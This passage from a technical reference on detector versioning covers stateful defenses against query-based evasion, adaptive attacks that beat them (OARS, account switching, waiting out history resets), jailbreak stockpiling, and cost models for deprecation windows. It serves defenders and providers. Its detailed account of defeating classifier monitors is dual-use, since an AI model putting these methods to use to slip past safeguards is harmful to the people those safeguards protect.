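The unmodified attacks triggered a detection about every 51 queries, the minimum possible for a system that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. The adapted attack lasted about 138 queries per account.

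An attacker who knew when a detection was coming could wait for the query history to expire instead of losing accounts. If the provider kept queries for 100 hours, avoiding 97 detections this way would take over a year.

Closing an account as soon as an attack is detected lets the attacker learn which query triggered detection. Chen and colleagues suggest closing accounts only at preset query counts, each 10% higher than the last. This hides the exact query but allows up to 10% more queries per account, so the adapted attack would need about 88 accounts instead of 97.

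The system's false positive rate was 0.1%, which is too high for automatic bans. A customer sending 1,000 unrelated images a day would lose an account about once a day. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate.

Li and colleagues' system, Blacklight, keeps one history for all accounts, so an attacker gains nothing by switching accounts. It refuses suspicious queries instead of closing accounts, so a false alarm denies an honest user only one answer. The system reduces each image to 50 short codes and refuses the query if more than 25 match those of an earlier image. It detected every attack in the main tests, usually within two to seven queries, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. When attackers could keep switching accounts, the same attacks beat the system by Chen and colleagues 78% to 100% of the time.

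Blacklight has to clear its history periodically to save space. Li and colleagues calculated that if it did so once a day, the fastest attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to finish an attack, which is longer than OpenAI's old moderation model was in service (less than two years).

### Attackers who adapt to the monitoring

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) showed that such estimates were far too optimistic. When a system refuses a query, the attacker learns that the system has matched it to a similar earlier query. Feng and colleagues used this information to adapt six existing attacks, an approach they call OARS. On CIFAR-10, the original NES attack never succeeded against Blacklight, but the adapted version succeeded 99% of the time. It needed an average of 1,540 queries, compared with about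 900 without a defence.

In tests of four stateful systems, at least one attack beat each system at least 99% of the time. At commercial prices, the extra queries cost at most about $18 per altered image. Making Blacklight stricter raised its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

Attackers didn't need to adapt to the system that Chen and colleagues had built, because newer attacks used so few queries that between two and 21 accounts were enough. Some of this improvement came from an easier task, since the attacks that needed only two or three accounts accepted any wrong label, while the 2019 tests required a particular one. But the easier task is all an attacker needs to accomplish against a detector that only flags or passes.

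Feng and colleagues also ran a small test on text. Blacklight had reduced the success of an attack that swaps words in film reviews from 100% to 0%. Their adapted attack succeeded 78% of the time, but it changed a fifth of the words on average, which would spoil many messages.

Better tuning can't remove the conflict between catching attackers and refusing honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rates of a broad class of stateful defenses. One response, proposed in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), is to look for patterns over time in the classifier's answers as well as similarity between queries.

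The papers introducing several newer systems reported that OARS never succeeded against them. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) retested three of these systems and beat all of them with other attacks. It then added random cropping to AdvQDet, the strongest of the three. Cropping keeps a random part of each image and enlarges it, so the attacker no longer controls the exact image the system processes. The table gives the share of 200 images for which the attack succeeded in at least one run.

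| Largest change allowed to a pixel | Runs | AdvQDet | AdvQDet with random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of its range | 1 | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 5% | 10 | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 9% | 22 | 75.5% | 49.0% |

The AdvQDet paper used the 5% limit in its tests, so the bottom row gives the attacker more freedom than those tests did. Repeated runs are realistic if the system clears its history regularly. With daily resets, 22 runs would take about three weeks.

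Random cropping roughly halved the attack's success rate at the 5% limit, but a more intensive attack raised the single-run success rate from 11% to 17%. Ali and colleagues let the attacker see scores in these tests and didn't test a label-only version, so hiding the scores might have helped further. Like a moving-target defence, random cropping can give customers different results for the same image.

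AdvQDet also raised many false alarms when legitimate inputs looked alike. Even at the less sensitive of two settings, 73% of the pictures of one speed-limit sign triggered it. A text service could have the same problem with standard emails or posts that many people copy.

These systems help little against an attacker who sends few queries to the real detector, such as one who has trained a surrogate. Chen and colleagues' system can't detect anything before the 51st query, and the language model that reworded political claims stopped after ten tries.

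### Watching accounts and addresses

Attackers control the content of their queries, so they can often make it look less suspicious. Other signals are harder for them to change. Stein and colleagues describe phishers who got past Facebook's text filters by adding punctuation, formatting codes and images to their messages. Facebook then began to use the messages' IP addresses, and the phishers had to route their traffic through networks of hijacked computers. Facebook also counted events across the whole site, such as how often people had posted a link in the past hour, and updated these counts within 15 milliseconds.

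A detector provider could look for accounts that share an IP address or payment card, or that take turns testing versions of the same text. This lets it catch an attacker who keeps each account below the rate limit. But it may also group honest people who share a school or office network, and an attacker can separate the accounts again by paying for different IP addresses and cards.

Such monitoring requires the provider to keep records about its customers. Chen and colleagues note that storing queries longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. Their system and Blacklight both keep a condensed form of each image instead of the original. Providers that follow the EU code's rule on deleting submitted content could compare queries over time only if the code allowed them to keep this condensed form.

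### Detectors that attackers can copy

All these measures depend on queries passing through the provider's servers, so they don't slow an attacker who has a copy of the detector. If the attacker's machine can run the copy 1,000 times a second, the 200,000-query search takes 200 seconds. The provider sees only the finished evasion, which may come from an account that has never sent a suspicious query. Chen and colleagues state that their system assumes the weights are secret.

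A detector that runs on the customer's machine has much the same weakness, even if the vendor encrypts the weights. The vendor can build a query limit into the program, but an attacker can get around it by running several copies, restoring an earlier state of the machine, or altering the program.

Even if an attacker has a copy of a classifier, the provider keeps some protection when its decisions also depend on information that isn't in the copy. For example, Facebook's classifiers used counts and account histories from its own servers. An attacker with a copy could write a message with wording that the classifier would pass, but couldn't tell in advance how Facebook would judge the account that sent it.

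## Why providers keep old versions available

A provider that shuts down an old version takes it away from customers as well as attackers. Many customers have built rules around that version's scores, and a better detector can break those rules.

### Setting thresholds again

*Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* (Dadok, 2018) describes this problem at Sift Science, which scores online transactions for fraud from 0 to 100. Customers choose a threshold, such as 95, and block or review everything above it. Each new model ranked transactions better than the last, but the share above a given threshold could still jump. A rise from 20% to 21% gives a customer's staff 5% more to check, while a rise from 0.5% to 1.5% gives them three times as much.

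As a hypothetical example, suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts a day, 100 of them toxic, and its moderators can review 200.

| Version and threshold | Posts flagged | Toxic posts caught | Acceptable posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.5 | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| New version, 0.5 | 600 | 90 | 510 |
| New version, 0.7 | 200 | 75 | 125 |

If the forum raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the new version catches 15 more toxic posts than the old one and flags 15 fewer acceptable ones. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 would send moderators three times as many posts as they can review.

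The forum can keep the number of flagged posts at 200 using only the new version's scores for a typical day. But to find out how many toxic posts the new version misses, someone has to read and label posts, including some that it passed. With about 700 toxic posts, the forum could estimate the share caught to within about three percentage points. It receives that many in a week, but a site with one toxic post a day would need almost two years. Small customers therefore have to rely on the provider's figures, which may not apply to their material, or wait to see what goes wrong.

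Some customers also combine the score with other information. Krisiloff (2019), in *Churning Out Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of a system that raises an alert if a web address scores above 0.9, or if it scores above 0.5 and is on a blacklist. If retraining raises the scores of all .com addresses, the customer may have to adjust both thresholds.

### Negative flips

Even a customer who finds the right threshold will see some decisions change for the worse. These negative flips can affect acceptable inputs as well as attacks. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures how common they are:

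negative flip rate = inputs the old version got right and the new one gets wrong / all inputs tested

In the forum example, the old version makes 180 mistakes a day and the new one, at 0.7, makes 150, so accuracy rises from 98.2% to 98.5%. The new version might correct 90 old mistakes and make 60 new ones, which is a negative flip rate of 0.6%. Users will notice the 60 new mistakes more than the 90 corrections, especially if their posts had always gone through before.

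Krisiloff, then at the security company FireEye, measured this with a malware classifier for Windows programs. He trained the first version on files collected between January and August 2017, retrained it after adding its mistakes from September and October to the training data, and tested both versions on files from November and December. Accuracy rose from 99.10% to 99.33%, but the new version made 246 mistakes that the old one had not. Judging from these figures, it corrected roughly 700, so customers would have got about one new mistake for every three corrected.

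When Krisiloff retrained the classifier by adding to the old model instead of building a new one, the number of new mistakes fell to 113, and accuracy was no lower.

Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, updated classifiers every three months and counted the malware that each update caused them to miss. They compared three training methods. The first used only the latest apps, and the second used all the apps collected so far. The third used the latest apps but penalized outputs that differed from the old version's, more heavily for apps that the old version had classified correctly. The table shows averages for a neural network, tested on current and earlier apps.

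| Update method | Newly missed, 2017–2019 malware | Caught, 2017–2019 malware | Newly missed, 2014–2018 malware | Caught, 2014–2018 malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest apps only | 3.2% | 84.0% | 2.9% | 84.9% |
| All apps so far | 1.2% | 87.1% | 0.5% | 92.3% |
| Latest apps, with penalty | 1.1% | 83.7% | 1.8% | 81.3% |

With a linear classifier, the share of newly missed malware reached 6.4%. Training on all the samples worked best overall, but antivirus vendors receive hundreds of thousands of new ones a day and can't easily retrain on all of them. The penalty reduced the number of flips, but the classifier also caught less malware on the older collection.

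The penalty could also help attackers by keeping old evasions working, because it pulls the new version's output towards the old one's on every app, including those the old version got wrong. Ghiani and colleagues didn't test this. A provider that uses such a penalty to spare its customers new errors should therefore measure the carry-over share as well as the negative flip rate.

Negative flips also occur in products that people use. *A Study of the Relationship Between Antivirus Regressions and Label Changes* (Gashi, Sobesto and Mason, 2014) reports that several antivirus products missed malware that they had detected earlier. Customers can't find every flip by checking borderline inputs, because inputs that the old version classified with high confidence can flip too, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). The same paper reports that flips are most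 likely when the new version adds categories.

The best argument for a long deprecation window is that it gives customers time to test the new version on their own sites while they can still switch back. The provider can measure how often verdicts change between versions on its own test material, but only customers can find out which changes matter on their sites. After the old version is shut down, a customer who finds a serious problem must either accept the new mistakes or change providers.

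### Perspective and changing scores

Customers can't put off an update if the provider never freezes a version. Google's Perspective service, which scores text for toxicity, offered no versions that customers could pin. Its developer, Jigsaw, retrained the model from time to time and warned that it could not announce every change.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on published research. They rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Its published scores dated from before September 2020. By February 2023, the number of prompts that Perspective rated as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same.

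They also rescored the output of 37 language models on HELM, a public benchmark that had existed for about six months. The toxicity scores of 13 models changed, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. HELM's maintainers had scored each model when they added it, so the ranking compared results from different versions of Perspective.

Methods for making language models less toxic had the same problem. The paper introducing UDDIA, a recent method, took the older methods' results from an earlier paper instead of rescoring their output. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything, UDDIA's worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but it compared less well with the other methods than before.

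The newer scores may well have been more accurate. The errors came from mixing versions, which researchers could have avoided if Jigsaw had numbered them. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore every model.

That remedy will stop working after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw stopped considering requests for new access or higher limits after February, and it offers no help with migration. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. In 140 of them, researchers used it as a measuring instrument to study online discussions, filter training data or evaluate language models, and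 nobody will be able to repeat those measurements once the service ends.

Perspective's history is strong evidence that providers should name and freeze versions. It is weaker evidence for any particular deprecation window, because researchers may want to check a result many years later, after any commercial window would have closed.

### Two faulty security updates

Providers also have reason not to replace a detector too quickly. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a routine update to its virus definitions that wrongly flagged svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run. The false alarm affected computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, according to US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010).

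The news agency AFP reported in *McAfee* (2010) that the update had sent computers at universities, hospitals and businesses into endless restarts. McAfee initially estimated that the problem affected less than half a percent of its customers, and blamed a recent change to its testing environment.

McAfee released a corrected file the same day, but many affected machines could not download it. Companies had distributed the definitions through a central tool, which spread the faulty file faster. According to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, the same tool could not undo the damage because the affected machines had lost their network connections.

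CrowdStrike, another security company, caused a much larger failure on 19 July 2024. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released an update to its detection rules at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the update crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

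CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the rules and the program that applied them. A rule of this type could check 21 pieces of information about an event, but the program supplied only 20. Until July, every such rule had accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the program tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. The company's tests missed the fault because they also accepted any value for the 21st item.

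CrowdStrike already released its main program in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it sent detection rules to everyone at once. Staying behind gave customers little protection because the fault affected every version of the program since February.

### What staged release would have caught

In a staged release, the provider sends an update to a small group first, watches for problems, and then sends it to larger groups. CrowdStrike's faulty rule crashed a machine the next time Windows reported a relevant event, so a short wait after updating the first group would probably have revealed the fault. If that group had contained 1% of the machines that crashed, the update would have disabled about 80,000 devices instead of eight million.

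McAfee's error would have been easier to miss. The first group to get the update would have needed to include machines with the right version of Windows. According to eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*, those machines would also have needed a scanning option turned on that was off by default. The affected machines lost their network connections, so they could not have reported a fault, and McAfee would have had to notice that some machines had stopped reporting.

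CrowdStrike now releases its detection rules in stages, which it says should reveal crashes, slow performance and sudden increases in false alarms. It does not list missed malware. A machine that has just let malware through looks healthy, so a staged release can't replace tests on malware that the old version caught.

Both companies learned of their mistakes within hours, so the failures are good reasons to stage releases and to be able to return quickly to the previous one, but they do little to justify keeping an old version for six months. A hosted text detector also can't crash its customers' computers, although it could suddenly block most of a site's posts.

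Security vendors in Microsoft's partner programme must now release updates gradually and monitor the results, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). CrowdStrike also lets customers pin a version of the detection rules, as it announced in *One Year Later* (2025). Pinning protects customers from the next faulty update, but it also keeps them on older rules that attackers may have had time to test malware against.

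### Published retirement policies

OpenAI promises customers a minimum period of notice before it retires a model. Microsoft instead specifies which versions of its Defender antivirus product it still supports, and the old program remains on the customer's machine. Google Cloud refers customers of its App Engine hosting service to its terms of service for the length of the notice period.

| Product | Policy |
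|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | At least 6 months' notice |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | At least 3 months' notice |
| OpenAI, preview models | Notice may be as short as 2 weeks |
| Google Cloud, App Engine features | Available for at least the period in the terms of service |
| Perspective | No pinned versions; the whole service ends on 31 December 2026 |
| Microsoft Defender, program and engine | Full support for the newest monthly release; help with upgrading for the two before it |
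| Microsoft Defender, detection updates | New updates up to several times a day; customers can delay them or go back |
| Open-weight classifiers | No shutdown is possible for copies that people have downloaded |

OpenAI can give less notice if safety or compliance requires it, so the company can retire a detector in an emergency without breaking its policy.

OpenAI gave its old moderation model the full six months' notice, but it announced the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026 and will shut them down three months later, on 14 January 2027. Both seem to be generally available models, and OpenAI lists no safety or compliance reason for retiring them. The published minimum is therefore an imperfect guide to how long a version will last.

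Microsoft treats frequent changes to Defender as normal. In *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint's Safe Deployment Practices* (2024), Weber explains that the company tests detection updates on its own devices, then sends them to early-access customers and finally to everyone else in stages. It also keeps these updates out of the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. Monthly program updates roll out more slowly, first to volunteers, then to 10% of other devices, and gradually to the rest.

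Defender's customers mostly want the product to stop malware and may never see a score, whereas moderation customers often set score thresholds and write rules around them. This difference justifies some extra notice for text detectors, but not necessarily six months.

Open-weight classifiers are at the other extreme. Meta has published the weights of Llama Guard, and Google those of ShieldGemma, so customers can run them on their own machines. A researcher can repeat a test on the same weights decades later, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues recommend such models for new research. Users of these two also have to record the written policy they gave the model, because it determines what counts as harmful. Attackers can keep a copy and test their attacks on it just as easily.

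### Alternatives to live access

A six-month window keeps an old version open to everyone in order to meet several different needs. Most of them don't require that.

| Need | What would meet it |
|---|---|
| Setting new thresholds | Both versions for a limited time, or stored texts and scores |
| Recovering from a bad update | A quick way back for days or weeks |
| Showing why a post was blocked | A log of the version, score, threshold and date |
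| Repeating a disputed test | Restricted access to an archived copy |
| Checking published measurements | Archived scores |
| Scoring new texts for comparison with old results | Restricted access to an archived copy |
| Avoiding changes to software | A fixed interface to a changing detector |

Even setting new thresholds may not require the old version. A forum that has kept last month's posts and their scores can run the new version on the same posts and compare the scores. A customer who couldn't keep the posts, perhaps for privacy reasons, needs to run both versions on new ones.

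Logs are enough to establish what the detector decided, but not what it would have decided if one sentence had been different, which an author accused of using AI might want to know. For such cases, the provider could keep a copy of the old version offline and let universities, courts and researchers use it under a strict daily limit. At 20 tests a day, an attacker who gained access would need 1,000 days to run the 20,000 tests in the linear example, while an expert witness might need only a few dozen tests in total.

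Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections. They published identifiers and scores but not the texts, so users have to obtain those separately, and some may no longer be online. The archive gives future detectors a fixed standard for comparison, but it can't be used to score new texts or to recover the scores that Perspective gave before its earlier updates. The researchers have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions themselves. That would let people score new texts and perhaps recover the earlier scores, but it would also give everyone a permanent copy of the models.

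For customers who don't want to change their software, the provider can replace the detector but keep the interface fixed by converting the new scores to the old scale. It runs both versions on the same sample and, for each old score, finds the new score that the same share of inputs exceeds. In the forum example, it would report a new score of 0.7 as 0.5, so the forum would still flag 200 posts a day without changing anything. Dadok describes converting scores this way for some Sift Science customers and sending others a table of recommended thresholds.

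Conversion keeps the amount of flagged material steady, but it doesn't prevent negative flips. It also gives up some of the new version's benefit, since a forum with more moderators might have preferred to review 600 posts and catch 90 toxic ones. A scale based on all customers' traffic may not suit a medical forum or a gaming site, so the provider would need to check the larger customers separately. The provider should set the scale once, when it releases the new version, because repeatedly adjusting it to hold the flagged share constant could hide a real increase in abuse.

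Some customers will still need the old version itself, for example because their own rules require months of testing before any change. Under OpenAI's policy, some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's public shutdown. For a detector, dedicated capacity would stop outsiders from opening an account to practise on the old version, but the customer's own users could still test it by submitting posts to the customer's site.

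## How to set the deprecation window

The deprecation window is the last part of a version's service life, so a provider has to decide how long a version should last before choosing the window. A longer life spares the provider and its customers some of the disruption of replacements, such as new thresholds and unfamiliar mistakes, but it also gives attackers more time to use what they have found. The model below weighs these two effects. It was developed for this reference, and nobody has tested it against a provider's records.

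### Counting evaded days

Call a day evaded if a version is in service and at least one attacker already has a working evasion for it. Suppose the version stays in service for W days and working evasions arrive at a constant rate of λ per day, so the first takes 1/λ days on average. Suppose also that an evasion keeps working until shutdown. The chance that none has arrived by day t is e^(−λt), so the chance that day t is an evaded day is 1 − e^(−λt). Adding up these chances from release to shutdown gives the expected number of evaded days:

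G(W) = W − (1 − e^(−λW))/λ

Let K be the cost of replacing a version and h the cost of the harm done on an evaded day. A provider that replaces its detector every W days then has an average daily cost of

[K + hG(W)]/W

With a short life, the provider pays K often. With a long one, evaded days pile up. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the daily cost is least when

1 − (1 + λW)e^(−λW) = Kλ/h

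The left side starts at 0 and approaches 1 as W grows but never reaches it, so there is no best finite life if K ≥ h/λ. A new version brings at most 1/λ clean days on average, which are worth h/λ, so no schedule recovers a replacement cost that high.

When the best life is much shorter than 1/λ, it is roughly √(2K/(hλ)). A discovery rate four times as high therefore only halves it.

### A version that lasts 71 days

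Cunningham and colleagues recorded one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 test queries on Anthropic's newest classifier system. If real attackers succeed at the same rate and send 1,000 queries a day, the first evasion takes about 200 days on average. Suppose a replacement costs as much as ten days of evasion (K = 10h). For example, 500 customers might each spend $200 of staff time on new thresholds, while each day of evasion does $10,000 of harm. With these values, Kλ/h is 0.05, and the best service life is about 71 days.

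| Service life | Chance of an evasion by the last day | Expected evaded days | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14% | 2 | 0.40h |
| 71 days | 30% | 11 | 0.30h |
| 180 days | 59% | 61 | 0.40h |
| 365 days | 84% | 197 | 0.57h |
| 641 days | 96% | 449 | 0.72h |

The last row gives the service life of OpenAI's old moderation model. It is there only for scale, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often attackers probed that model.

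Any service life between 50 and 106 days costs at most 7% more than the best one, 71 days, so the provider could choose a round 60 or 90. The choice of K and the volume of attacks matter much more than the exact number of days. The next table gives the best service life in days for other values.

| Attack queries a day | Average days to first evasion | K = h | K = 10h | K = 100h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
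| 100 | 2,000 | 64 | 207 | 711 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 21 | 71 | 336 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 7 | 34 | none |

At 10,000 queries a day and K = 10h, even the best schedule costs 0.81h a day, compared with h a day if the version is never replaced. A provider in that position would gain more by limiting queries or making replacements cheaper for customers than by adjusting the schedule.

### Finding and repairing evasions

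The figures so far are for a provider that never notices an evasion. If the provider repairs the first evasion within 14 days and no second follows, a version kept in service for 180 days is evaded for about 8 days instead of 61. If evasions keep arriving at the same rate after each repair, the version is evaded for about 11 days.

Repairing evasions helps more here than replacing the detector often. If a provider replaces its detector every 71 days and notices no evasions, attackers have a working evasion 16% of the time. If it keeps each version for 180 days and repairs evasions within 14 days, that falls to about 6%, and customers face far fewer changes. The lower figure depends on the provider noticing evasions. If it repairs half of first evasions within 14 days and never finds the other half, attackers have a working evasion for about 35 of the 180 days.

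If attackers find evasions at a constant rate λ, an old version that nobody has evaded yet is no more likely to be evaded tomorrow than a new one. Replacing it on schedule helps only because the provider can't tell whether someone is already evading it undetected. Spending on evasion detection therefore also lets the provider keep versions in service longer, which gives customers more stability.

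Repairing a frozen version changes it, which is awkward for customers who pinned it to avoid changes. One compromise is to leave the version's scores unchanged and put a filter in front of it that blocks only the known evasion and similar ones. Most customers would see no difference, and the provider could log which filter was active.

### The cost of a notice period

Suppose instead that the provider keeps a version for a year and then gives 180 days' notice. Attackers have an 84% chance of having a working evasion on the day of the announcement, and they can evade the version on about 161 of the 180 days that follow. They could evade a new version released on the day of the announcement on about 61 of those days.

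How much the difference matters depends on who chooses the version. The next table shows the harm that the window adds when an attacker can pick either version, and when customers have pinned 5% of traffic to the old one. Harm is measured in days' worth of attacks on all traffic. The table assumes that attackers find evasions for the two versions independently and at the same rate.

| Deprecation window | Added harm, attackers choose | Added harm, 5% of traffic pinned |
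|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 11 days | 0.6 days |
| 30 days | 24 days | 1.2 days |
| 90 days | 63 days | 3.0 days |
| 180 days | 105 days | 5.0 days |

If shutting the old version down at once would cause customers an extra 10h of harm through rushed work, 180 days' notice is worth giving in the pinned case, where it adds only 5h of harm. Where attackers choose the version, even two weeks' notice adds slightly more harm than it prevents.

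Attackers evade the detector on about 100 more days at a forum that stays on the old version for 180 days than at one that switches immediately. A provider should say so in the retirement notice.

### When the discovery rate changes

One discovery is too few to estimate λ well. At 1,000 queries a day and K = 10h, the best service life for a version is about 400 days at the low end of the 95% interval (0.1 discoveries per million queries) and about 37 days at the high end (28 per million). Attack volume is just as uncertain. The automated attack that UK AISI reported needed 660,000 to 800,000 queries, which would take about two years at 1,000 a day and about a week at 100,000.

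The rate also probably rises as a version ages and attackers accumulate answers. In the earlier linear detector example, an attacker making 100 queries a day has no way to evade the detector before day 200 and almost certainly has one afterwards, so the best time to retire the version is just before day 200.

In a less extreme case, the discovery rate starts at zero and rises in proportion to the version's age, with the first evasion still taking 200 days on average. The best life is then about 95 days instead of 71, because the early days are safer. But attackers have a 93% chance of having found an evasion after a year, and they can evade the version for about 176 days of the 180-day window instead of 161. This makes a long window on an old version even harder to justify. Drift is another reason against a long window, since *REPLICANT* found older malware classifiers easier to evade even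 for attackers who had never studied them.

Attackers can evade some new versions from the day of release. If they hold two independent evasions for the old version, and each has a 30% chance of working on the next one, they can evade about half of new versions immediately (1 − 0.7² = 51%). Replacement can gain clean days only on the other half, whatever the schedule, so h becomes h/2 in the formula for the best life. The best life then rises from about 71 days to about 106, even though attackers do more harm than before. If attackers could evade 95% of new versions from the start, there would be no best life, because replacing a version would hardly ever stop them.

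### Attackers who wait

In the model, an evasion does harm from the day someone finds it, but an attacker may save it. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* analyses this choice for language model jailbreaks. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and block, but an attacker who saves it can use it later on a more capable model, if it still works.

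The post assumes that a saved jailbreak's chance of still working halves every L months, and that its value grows by one unit each time model capabilities double, which takes τ months. After a wait of Δ months, its expected value is

2^(−Δ/L) × (1 + Δ/τ)

This is greatest when the attacker waits Δ = L/ln 2 − τ, or doesn't wait if that is negative. The post sets τ to 4.3 months, based on measurements of how fast the length of tasks that AI can complete is growing. With that value, the attacker's best wait is almost zero for a jailbreak with a three-month half-life, about four months for one with a six-month half-life, and just over a year for one with a twelve-month half-life.

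The half-life depends partly on how often the provider replaces its detector and partly on the carry-over share, the fraction of evasions that survive each replacement. With a replacement every 180 days, the same calculation gives a wait of less than three weeks if 30% survive and about a year if 70% survive. Changing the detector in ways that break old evasions therefore discourages stockpiling more than changing it often does.

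The post uses a toy model and acknowledges that the value of misuse might level off or grow faster than assumed. It offers no evidence of stockpiling. The argument also barely applies to a spammer facing a moderation service, who gains nothing by waiting for a better language model. Where it does apply, a quiet period after release is probably weak evidence that a safeguard is working.

Once a shutdown date is announced, attackers who have saved an evasion that won't carry over to later versions have a reason to use it before that date. The harm per evaded day may therefore be higher during the window than before it. But the date also discourages new searches towards the end of the window. If a search takes 200 days on average, an attacker who starts from scratch with 30 days left has only a 14% chance of finding an evasion in time. So a provider should watch most closely for evasions soon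 after the announcement, when attackers who have saved them still have time to use them.

### Fixed or unpredictable dates

If an announced date helps attackers, a provider might consider replacing versions at random times. The usual argument for this comes from FlipIt, a game that van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) devised to study secret break-ins. An attacker and a defender compete for a resource, such as a password. Either can take control at any time by making a move, and they learn who holds the resource only when they move. Each move carries a fixed penalty, and a player's score is the share of time in control minus the average penalty per unit of time.

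If neither player learns anything during the game, moving at equal intervals from a random starting point beats every other schedule with independent intervals and the same average rate. But if the attacker, on moving, learns when the defender last moved, it can work out when the defender will move next and retake the resource immediately afterward. Exponentially distributed intervals remove this advantage, because the time since the last move no longer helps to predict the next one. In simulations, van Dijk and colleagues did better still by adding a fixed wait before each random interval.

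In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues applied this to the common rule that employees must change passwords every 90 days. They assumed that control of an email account is worth $2 a day and a reset costs $17. With fixed 90-day resets, an attacker who knows the schedule controls the account almost all the time. If stealing a password costs the attacker $16, the best random schedule averages 74 days between resets. The defender then nets about $0.24 a day, though the attacker still makes $1.14. If stealing a password costs $20, the defender should reset it every ten days on average, because the attacker's best response is then to give up.

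The same logic gives a rule for driving attackers away. Suppose a new evasion costs an attacker as much as they gain from using it for 30 days. In FlipIt, a defender who moves more often than every 30 days leaves even a well-informed attacker with no profit, and moving every 60 days is enough against an attacker who learns nothing during the game. But if ten attackers share the cost and each benefits fully, the 30-day limit falls to three days, and a detector provider could rarely replace versions that fast.

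FlipIt's warning about fixed dates applies less well to detectors than to passwords. A FlipIt attacker regains control as soon as they make a move, but an attacker facing a new detector usually has to search for an evasion first. Tulane University's *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time* adds this search to FlipIt, which brings the game closer to the exposure model. If attackers search continuously, knowing the replacement date doesn't help them find an evasion sooner.

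Random dates can even do harm in that case. If the provider draws each service life from an exponential distribution with a mean of 71 days, instead of replacing every version after exactly 71 days, the share of evaded days rises from 16% to 26%. This happens because attackers have much longer to exploit the occasional version with a very long life. Fixed dates can also be effective against an attacker who sees everything the defender does. In a game with several targets and tight budgets on both sides, *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) proves that defending at regular intervals is a best response to an attacker who moves at random and doesn't adapt.

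Customers need to plan, so a provider should publish the latest date a version will stay in service, and keep the right to change or withdraw the version earlier. Unpredictable timing is more useful for actions customers don't have to plan around, such as adding a filter for a known evasion or checking accounts for signs of probing.

### From red-team effort to harm

The value of h is the hardest part of the model to estimate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) offers a way to estimate it for severe misuse of language models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper, a hypothetical developer pays a red team to get harmful requests past its safeguards and records how many each member fulfils in a given amount of time. The developer then adds the time a real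 attacker would lose to account bans, which it estimates in a separate test.

The next step is to ask how many attackers would put up with the delay. The expected annual damage is

a × D × ∫ p(t)f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage done by a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards lower p(t) because attackers spend part of their time getting around them.

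As an invented example, suppose there are ten attempts a year, half by attackers who give up after 30 days and half by attackers who give up after 90. Without safeguards, their chances of success are 2% and 10%, which gives 0.6 successes a year. If safeguards delay each attacker by 60 days, the patient attackers have only 30 days left for their project, so their chance falls to 2%, and the others have almost no chance. That leaves about 0.1 successes a year. A universal jailbreak that anyone can use removes the delay, and the expected damage rises sixfold.

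The risk takes time to rise, however. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak appearing while a model was in service, and the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit because attackers still needed time for the rest of their projects. They concluded that requiring the developer to correct the problem within one month would be enough in this case. The one-month deadline is a placeholder, and the three-month figure comes from example parameters rather than data.

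The exposure model assumes that every evaded day is equally harmful, which is too pessimistic for harms of this kind. If an evasion does no harm in its first 90 days, a version kept in service for 180 days has about 18 harmful days on average instead of 61. Spam and harassment, however, do harm as soon as the message gets through. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some severe threats may also move too fast for their argument and leave those as an open problem.

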